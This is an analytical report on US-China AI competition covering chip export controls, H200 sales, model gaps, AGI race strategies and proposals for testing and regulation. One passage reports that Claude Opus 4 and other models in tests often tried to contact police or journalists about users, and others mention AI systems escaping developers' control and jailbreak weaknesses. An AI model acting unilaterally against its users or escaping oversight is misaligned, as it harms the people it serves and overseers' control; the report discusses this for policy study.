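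Egan names the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, India, Australia and the United Kingdom as priority partners. The Trump administration had already started working with the Gulf states. Its May 2025 agreement with the Emirates includes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. She supports such deals if they come with security measures and do not let the Gulf states overtake the United States in compute.

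However, each chip sold to a partner could end up serving a Chinese customer. Brazil is a sharp example of this conflict. Egan wants a special partnership to draw it closer to the United States, while the November rule puts it among five countries that need licenses because of diversion. The exemption for American companies makes the rule less restrictive, but it also means that Brazilians can get advanced compute most easily by renting it from an American firm, and they worry about that dependence.

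Open Philanthropy had earlier worried about chasing technological superiority, but it paid for the report, so it evidently did not rule out a strategy for extending America's lead.

### The H200 decision

The H200 is an advanced Nvidia chip that can train and run large models. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began to consider license applications case by case. The chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the U.S. government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

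Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the change for months. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". The usual case for selling is that Chinese developers who build on American chips will stay dependent on them, and that their money will pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips instead of Huawei's. The case against, as the Institute for Security and Technology presents it, is that the sales provide China with high-end chips it would not otherwise have, which it can use to build better frontier models.

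Members of Congress were uneasy about selling AI chips to China. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in February, the Democrat Sydney Kamlager-Dove pressed David Peters, who leads export enforcement, on how many H200s the government had approved for sale. Peters said that Nvidia had not yet sold any, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By November senators had bills that would let Congress review licenses for AI chips to China, have the Commerce Department track chips after sale, and compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment.

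Sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China stayed small for most of the year. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found in July that more Chinese companies had licenses but deliveries were still negligible. By August, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

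On November 17 Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to October 25, but did not explain why it had stopped. The same article says that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. Most of these cannot have been part of that quarter's sales, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips comes to $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200.

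In Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET explains Beijing's reluctance by saying that China would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better chips from Nvidia. This weakens the argument that sales create dependence. China's leaders also see the risk of dependence, and they were willing to leave their own companies short of computing power to avoid it.

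The year's events mainly show that American licensing had less influence on the flow of chips than either side in Washington expected, because China was rationing them too. A ban would not necessarily have worked better, since Beijing must think it can live with the shortage, at least for a while, if it turns away 600,000 advanced chips. But Chinese companies wanted H200s, and Beijing could still let in the stock held in Hong Kong.

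Egan's report predates the decision, but large sales would fit poorly with her aim of keeping China from American compute that could give it a military or strategic advantage.

### How far behind Chinese models are

If chip controls work, Chinese models should trail American ones, and they do trail by months. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of seven months, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. More recent figures instead compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate of the gap in cyber abilities, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives two estimates for broader skills.

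| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, reported by The Decoder | Chinese and US models, general ability | 7 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Leading open and best closed models, cyber abilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, in Mozilla's report of September 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, from data by the evaluator METR | Open and closed models, length of tasks they can complete | About 4.4 months |

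Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American, so the last three rows roughly measure the national gap. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) went further and judged Chinese models to have seemingly caught up or even pulled ahead. That is plausible for open-weight models, but not for the frontier as a whole.

Egan expected the gap to widen as the controls took hold, but these figures give no sign that it has. They are weak evidence against the controls, though, because nobody knows how close Chinese companies would be with all the chips they wanted. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained, possibly in data centers abroad, on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States bans for China. If so, a properly enforced ban might have produced a wider gap. Tests of model quality also don't measure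 the controls' effect on deployment, since a company can have an excellent model but too few chips to offer it to everyone who wants it.

### Guard the frontier or spread American models

A gap of a few months matters less if most of the world chooses its AI on price. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, a CSIS analysis, suggests that America's focus on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper, open models. CSET's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* likewise describes the competition as increasingly about influence over the global AI ecosystem, with national security only one part of it.

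SCSP's October 2026 report *The Open Frontier* takes up this theme. Its subtitle, *How America Wins the AI Diffusion Race*, presents worldwide adoption as the goal. Schmidt and Selina Xu had already argued that American technology companies were distracted by AGI while China concentrated on near-term uses. This emphasis on adoption differs from the view that whoever builds the most capable system wins.

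China's strategy may also reinforce itself. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes how cheap open models spread AI through Chinese factories, logistics and robotics, which then generate real-world data. According to Gray and Gary, China had 2,027,200 factory robots at work in 2024 and the United States had 393,700.

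It is less clear whether China is ahead in adoption. Gray and Gary compare three surveys with conflicting results. In a 2024 poll, 83 percent of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones. McKinsey found almost no difference in March 2025. In November 2025, Microsoft estimated that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, against 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese, although China's larger population still gave it more users. Some American use also relies on Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

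American companies have their own reasons to want more open models. In August Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter that measures American leadership by how far an open ecosystem spreads through the economy, rather than by any single frontier model. Microsoft rents out computers that run such models, so it benefits whichever model customers choose.

Spreading open models conflicts with guarding the frontier, because China can download them too. Egan notes that abilities spread especially fast once a developer publishes its weights. Chinese open models are only about four months behind, which makes it hard to compromise by releasing models that are good but not the best, much as she would share compute below the frontier. An American model old enough to release safely might be too old to win many users, and a newer one would give away most of the lead that the chip controls are supposed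 to protect.

### What a lead is worth

In CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published in September 2026, Andrew Lohn questions the race itself, arguing that neither building nor deploying the best AI is a sufficient goal. A country must turn its better AI into a specific advantage over a competitor, and that advantage into a result worth having, such as profit or success in war, and it can fail at any step. It therefore needs a "theory of victory", an account of how its advantage will lead to that result despite the competitor's best efforts to prevent it.

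Lohn considers eight types of competitive advantage, with examples from chess, athletics, finance and other fields. In each, better AI can be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive. He expects it to be decisive in some cases but not many, because bottlenecks unrelated to AI will get in the way, adversaries will find countermeasures, and one side's superiority may be too small and brief to exploit.

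He then describes six theories of victory. Dominance, in which the stronger side imposes its will, has been America's main approach. Denial, which stops an adversary from reaching its goals, is the rationale for export controls. Cooperation means pursuing gains that both sides can share, for instance by spreading the supply chain across partners. Egan's strategy combines dominance at the frontier, denial toward China and cooperation with everyone else. The H200 policy is harder to classify, since the administration was selling China a chip it had previously withheld while still banning better ones.

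The estimates of the gap support Lohn's doubts about brief leads. Four months is not long for an army to buy a new system, train people to use it and change how it fights. But Egan believes that advantages in compute reinforce themselves, because the country with more chips can run more experiments and improve faster. If she is right, a small lead could grow into one that China cannot close, and denial would be worth large sacrifices. If leads keep closing within months, as they have so far, the United States is losing sales and straining partnerships for a short delay, and it needs a clearer idea of how to use that time.

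## The dangers of advanced AI and the case for regulation

The value of a lead matters most for AGI, because some strategists expect the first country to build it to gain an advantage that no rival can undo. Authors at SCSP, RAND and CNAS disagree about whether that would happen, and therefore about whether the United States should race to build AGI. They disagree less about what the government should require of the companies building these systems.

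### SCSP's plan to win

In January 2025 SCSP sent Donald Trump's transition team a plan for beating China to AGI. SCSP's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* calls for several government programs at once, modeled on the Manhattan Project. One would put a computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region, with a general in charge, to speed construction and give the government its own access to AGI. SCSP also wants an infrastructure bank to offer cheap loans for large AGI projects.

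SCSP proposes that the National Security Council prepare options for the president to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that a rival has turned against the United States. It has in mind systems that could produce biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks on their own. It would also require US developers to meet cybersecurity standards.

The best argument for the plan is that preparation takes time. SCSP thinks the government organized for cyber warfare far too late, even though the Reagan administration foresaw the problem, and wants to avoid the same delay with AGI. Nobody knows which technical approach will lead to AGI, so several programs also guard against backing the wrong one.

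SCSP's evidence about China is weaker. SCSP names two Beijing institutes that openly aim at AGI and contrasts them with the lack of a named American program. But by its own account, one of the two is trying to make AGI safe and controllable, and private investment in AI in 2023 was almost nine times as high in the United States as in China.

SCSP's claim that several programs would be affordable because AGI depends on more than hardware is also doubtful. Four American companies alone expected to invest up to $320 billion in AI in 2025, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025). Buying the companies' systems would cost the government far less than trying to match them. SCSP also attributes the danger almost entirely to rivals and thieves, and does not discuss what would happen if an American system escaped its developers' control.

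### Schmidt's case against a Manhattan Project

Two months later SCSP's chairman, Eric Schmidt, endorsed a different view in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). He wrote it with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They oppose a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. They argue that satellites could easily spot the site and that China would not wait quietly for the United States to finish.

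*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country close to building a superintelligence would threaten all the others. If it kept control of the system, it could gain power over every other country, and if it lost control, the system could endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore have a reason to stop the project, and according to the paper they could do so fairly easily. They could begin with spying, go on to cyberattacks that spoil the training of the model, and in the extreme case bomb the data centers. A government that understands this should not expect a bid for dominance to succeed.

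"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that governments make clear which actions would provoke which responses, and build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Countries would still compete to use AI in their economies and armed forces, and would try to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists.

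The memo and the paper share many tools, including sabotage, chip controls and protection against theft. SCSP's programs also look less provocative if their purpose is to buy AI for national security and not to build a superintelligence. But SCSP wants the United States to "secure dominance for the next century", and Hendrycks and colleagues think that a bid for dominance leads to sabotage. An AGI cluster on a military base, run by a general, is close to the project they warn against. SCSP also wants the United States to be able to sabotage rivals while protecting its own systems from sabotage, whereas MAIM needs both sides to be vulnerable.

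The means the two texts propose are compatible, but their goals are not. The paper is Schmidt's own and does not commit SCSP to its positions. He has since moved further from the memo by treating AGI as a distraction.

The main practical weakness of MAIM is that a rival has to recognize a dangerous project in time, a problem that also arose in RAND's AGI exercises. Acting on a false alarm would start a needless conflict, but waiting for proof could mean acting too late. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, states will threaten sabotage anyway, and governments can only make those threats more orderly. This is a good answer if a lead in AI really would become insurmountable.

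### RAND's case for resilience

RAND's Michael Mazarr finds the deterrence argument compelling but does not want great powers to threaten each other with preventive war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first. They regard an all-out race as a serious danger to the United States in itself, and say that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is driving it. They want the country to make its AI industry and infrastructure harder to disrupt, and to develop defenses against the new military capabilities that AI might quickly give an adversary. They aim to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave later governments as many options as possible,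 rather than to win the race or slow it.

They take inspiration from developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, such as the missile submarine. Once a country had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, its enemy had less to gain from launching one. Similarly, China would have less reason to attack American data centers if the damage did not matter much, and the United States would have less reason to strike first if it could withstand a Chinese breakthrough. This conflicts with MAIM, which relies on AI projects staying easy to sabotage.

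*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, makes a more economic argument. It measures a country's success by its net benefits, meaning what it gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. A country with slightly worse models could therefore come out ahead if it coped better when models failed. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other.

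Resilience is a reasonable hedge, but a government has to decide what to protect before it knows what an adversary's AI will be able to do, and a large enough breakthrough could defeat any defense. Frelinger and Mueller work with RAND's center on the geopolitics of AGI, and RAND names Good Ventures, Longview and Open Philanthropy among its funders. A warning against racing suits donors worried about catastrophic risks, though some of them would like the strategy better if it also tried to slow AI down.

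### CNAS's four phases

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and asks how it would change the rivalry with China. He doubts that building AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a country would also have to use it for valuable tasks, and do so more cheaply than by other means. Andrew Lohn of CSET makes much the same point about AI in general.

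Stokes describes five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries. It could speed up economic growth, give one country more influence over the world's information, create new military capabilities, or have political effects at home and abroad. A country could also lose control of its AGI. SCSP's memo leaves out this fifth possibility, under which a country could win the race and still end up weaker.

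He then divides the future into four phases:

1. Both countries are pursuing AGI.
2. One is on the verge of building it.
3. One has AGI and the other does not.
4. Both have it.

Sabotage would probably be most tempting in the second phase, since the trailing country could still prevent its rival from finishing. But Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or outsiders cannot observe it. The two governments could then disagree about which phase they were in, which is a serious problem for any strategy that depends on timing.

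He advises the United States to keep its technology from helping Chinese AI, to run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from building AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first. He also wants diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China, and a technical system for tracking how close AI is to AGI. The presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

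These aims conflict. China will hesitate to share information with a government that is rehearsing how to stop its research. But the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons while spying on each other, so pursuing both aims is not hopeless. Stokes thinks governments have to manage this tension and cannot resolve it by choosing pure rivalry or pure cooperation.

He also gives a less alarming account of China than SCSP does. He writes that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but that it is not the guiding goal for Chinese AI developers that it is for Silicon Valley, and may never be. If he is right, an American crash program meant to beat China to AGI could help start that race.

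### How long a first mover's advantage would last

Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about how large the first mover's advantage would be and how long it would last.

| Source | First mover's advantage | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| SCSP, January 2025 | Could secure a century of dominance | Race, with several national programs |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, March 2025 | Potentially so great that rivals would attack to prevent it | Deter any bid for dominance |
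| Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026 | Uncertain, but belief in it makes the race dangerous | Prepare for any outcome |
| CNAS (Stokes), August 2026 | Not automatic; depends on how a country uses AGI | Compete and keep talking |

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* presents two economic views of whether an early lead in AGI would last. The first is that rivals invest, imitate and move resources into the new technology, so early leads shrink and the main uncertainty is how fast. The second is that AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that could let the leader entrench its position permanently. This might happen if AGI took over AI research, because the leader's systems could then improve themselves faster than a rival could copy them.

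A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters how long a lead would last. Suppose racing raises America's chance of reaching AGI first by 20 percentage points and the risk of a catastrophe by 2. Racing then makes sense only if the benefit of being first is more than a tenth as large as the harm from the catastrophe. The benefit of a permanent advantage over China might be that large, but the benefit of a few months' lead almost certainly would not.

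Leads in AI have lasted only months so far, which favors the first view. However, those leads arose when people still did most of the research, so they are limited evidence about what AGI would do.

The timing of the danger is also in dispute. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, considers whether the greatest risk lies in the uncertain period before AGI or in the race itself. Some contributors think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, and one alternative they propose is an "AI cartel" that would separate military and civilian uses.

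### Testing and incident reporting

The case for rules on developers depends less on who wins a race, because a government needs to know what its own country's AI can do either way. Egan and colleagues make the fullest argument for such rules in their November 2025 report for CNAS. They point out that the companies know how the models work, but the government knows far more about weapons and has the classified information needed to judge some of the dangers. They also expect dangerous abilities to appear in cheaper and foreign models soon after the best American ones. Testing an American model therefore gives officials some warning, but not much, because open-weight models are about four months behind.

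This testing was voluntary at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small government body, early access to their models. Both companies said that testing by CAISI and its British counterpart had helped them find weaknesses in their defenses against jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). Google, by contrast, released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing a brief safety document for it.

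Voluntary disclosure can also hurt honest companies. Anthropic drew criticism when it reported that its Claude Opus 4 model, given certain prompts, often tried to contact the police or journalists about a user's misconduct. Other leading models did the same in similar tests. Another developer reportedly received legal advice not to help the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because helping might expose it to lawsuits or regulation.

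The paper recommends giving CAISI $59.2 million a year, at least three times what it received in fiscal 2025, and having Congress protect whistleblowers at AI companies. It also recommends that officials plan for mandatory information sharing and testing in case voluntary cooperation fails. But officials may not notice that failure, because a company that stops sharing bad news can look like one that has none. Whistleblowers would help, but a reporting requirement would be more reliable. The paper favors waiting to impose requirements because early rules rest on projections and could burden companies without addressing the real dangers.

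They want the government to agree on a definition of an AI incident that covers attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures that threaten infrastructure or national security. They also want it to run regular incident exercises with companies and review what went wrong afterwards. They would even discuss incident response with adversaries.

They present all this as a way to protect innovation. American approvals of new reactors stopped for more than 30 years after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, they write, and a serious AI accident could produce a similar backlash. They cite Europe as a warning against too much regulation. Its share of notable AI models fell from just under a fifth in 2021 to 5.2 percent in 2024. But the EU's AI Act came into force only in August 2024, so it can explain little of that fall, although older European rules may have contributed.

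Founders Pledge paid for the report, but its recommendations are milder than many AI safety groups would like.

Jackson thinks resilience depends less on how companies build models than on how people deploy them and on the conditions around their use. A hospital that can keep working when its AI fails is safer whichever company made the model. Such resilience is a useful addition to testing, but it would do little against a model that helped someone make a biological weapon.

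### Protecting model weights

SCSP calls for stricter security than the CNAS paper does. It wants mandatory cybersecurity standards from the start and clear rules for protecting a model's weights. Anyone who steals the weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. SCSP had earlier warned against rushing into national regulation, but it evidently does not oppose all regulation, and it most readily accepts rules that keep American technology away from rivals.

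Security standards don't prevent a developer from deliberately publishing its model's weights. Egan and colleagues note that nobody could take back a published model that turned out to be capable of catastrophic cyberattacks. Open-weight models therefore have to be tested before release. In its memo, SCSP recognizes the problem and asks the government for "a simple position" on open models, but does not propose one.

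### State laws and preemption

Preemption, in which federal law bars or overrides state laws, would settle who makes the rules. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it that July by a vote of 99 to 1. Three CSET researchers had criticized the idea.

Egan and colleagues at CNAS take a middle position on federal preemption of state AI laws. They dislike a patchwork of state laws, which would cost companies money and hit start-ups hardest, and they think national security belongs with the federal government. But they also warn that broad preemption without a strong federal system would leave dangerous gaps and stop states from testing different approaches. A moratorium could have blocked California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents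 to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. Two of those measures closely resemble what Egan and colleagues want from the federal government, so preempting the law before Congress had a replacement would set back their own program.

### Slowing down and public opinion

None of these papers recommends a general slowdown. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and neither side could check that the other had stopped. Frelinger and Mueller explicitly decline to recommend restricting the pace of AI development.

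Egan and colleagues criticize the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. They say stopping then would have deprived the United States of transformative breakthroughs, but such a pause would have delayed most of them, not prevented them. The lack of a disaster since then also does not prove the risk was small.

The public is more willing to accept delay. In 2025 Gallup, working with SCSP, surveyed a nationally representative sample of American adults. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was 88 percent among Democrats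 and 79 percent among both Republicans and independents.

The wording makes this result less clear than it looks. Respondents chose whether to "maintain" rules, which is easier to support than creating new ones, and were not asked which rules they meant. The question also combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried only about personal data would have given the same answer as someone afraid of losing control of AI. On a more specific question about testing, 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, against 48 percent for the government and 37 percent for the companies themselves.

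In the same survey, 79 percent of respondents also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Vigers and Lall conclude that Americans want both progress and rules, and that public trust will affect how widely people adopt AI.

SCSP and Gallup's second study, published in September 2026, found that people's use of AI and their self-reported knowledge of it had risen significantly in a year (Gallup, *SCSP American Priorities for AI*, 2026). Other polls that autumn suggest that people were still worried about AI despite being more familiar with it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86 percent in favor of independent safety standards for AI companies. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*,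 2026).
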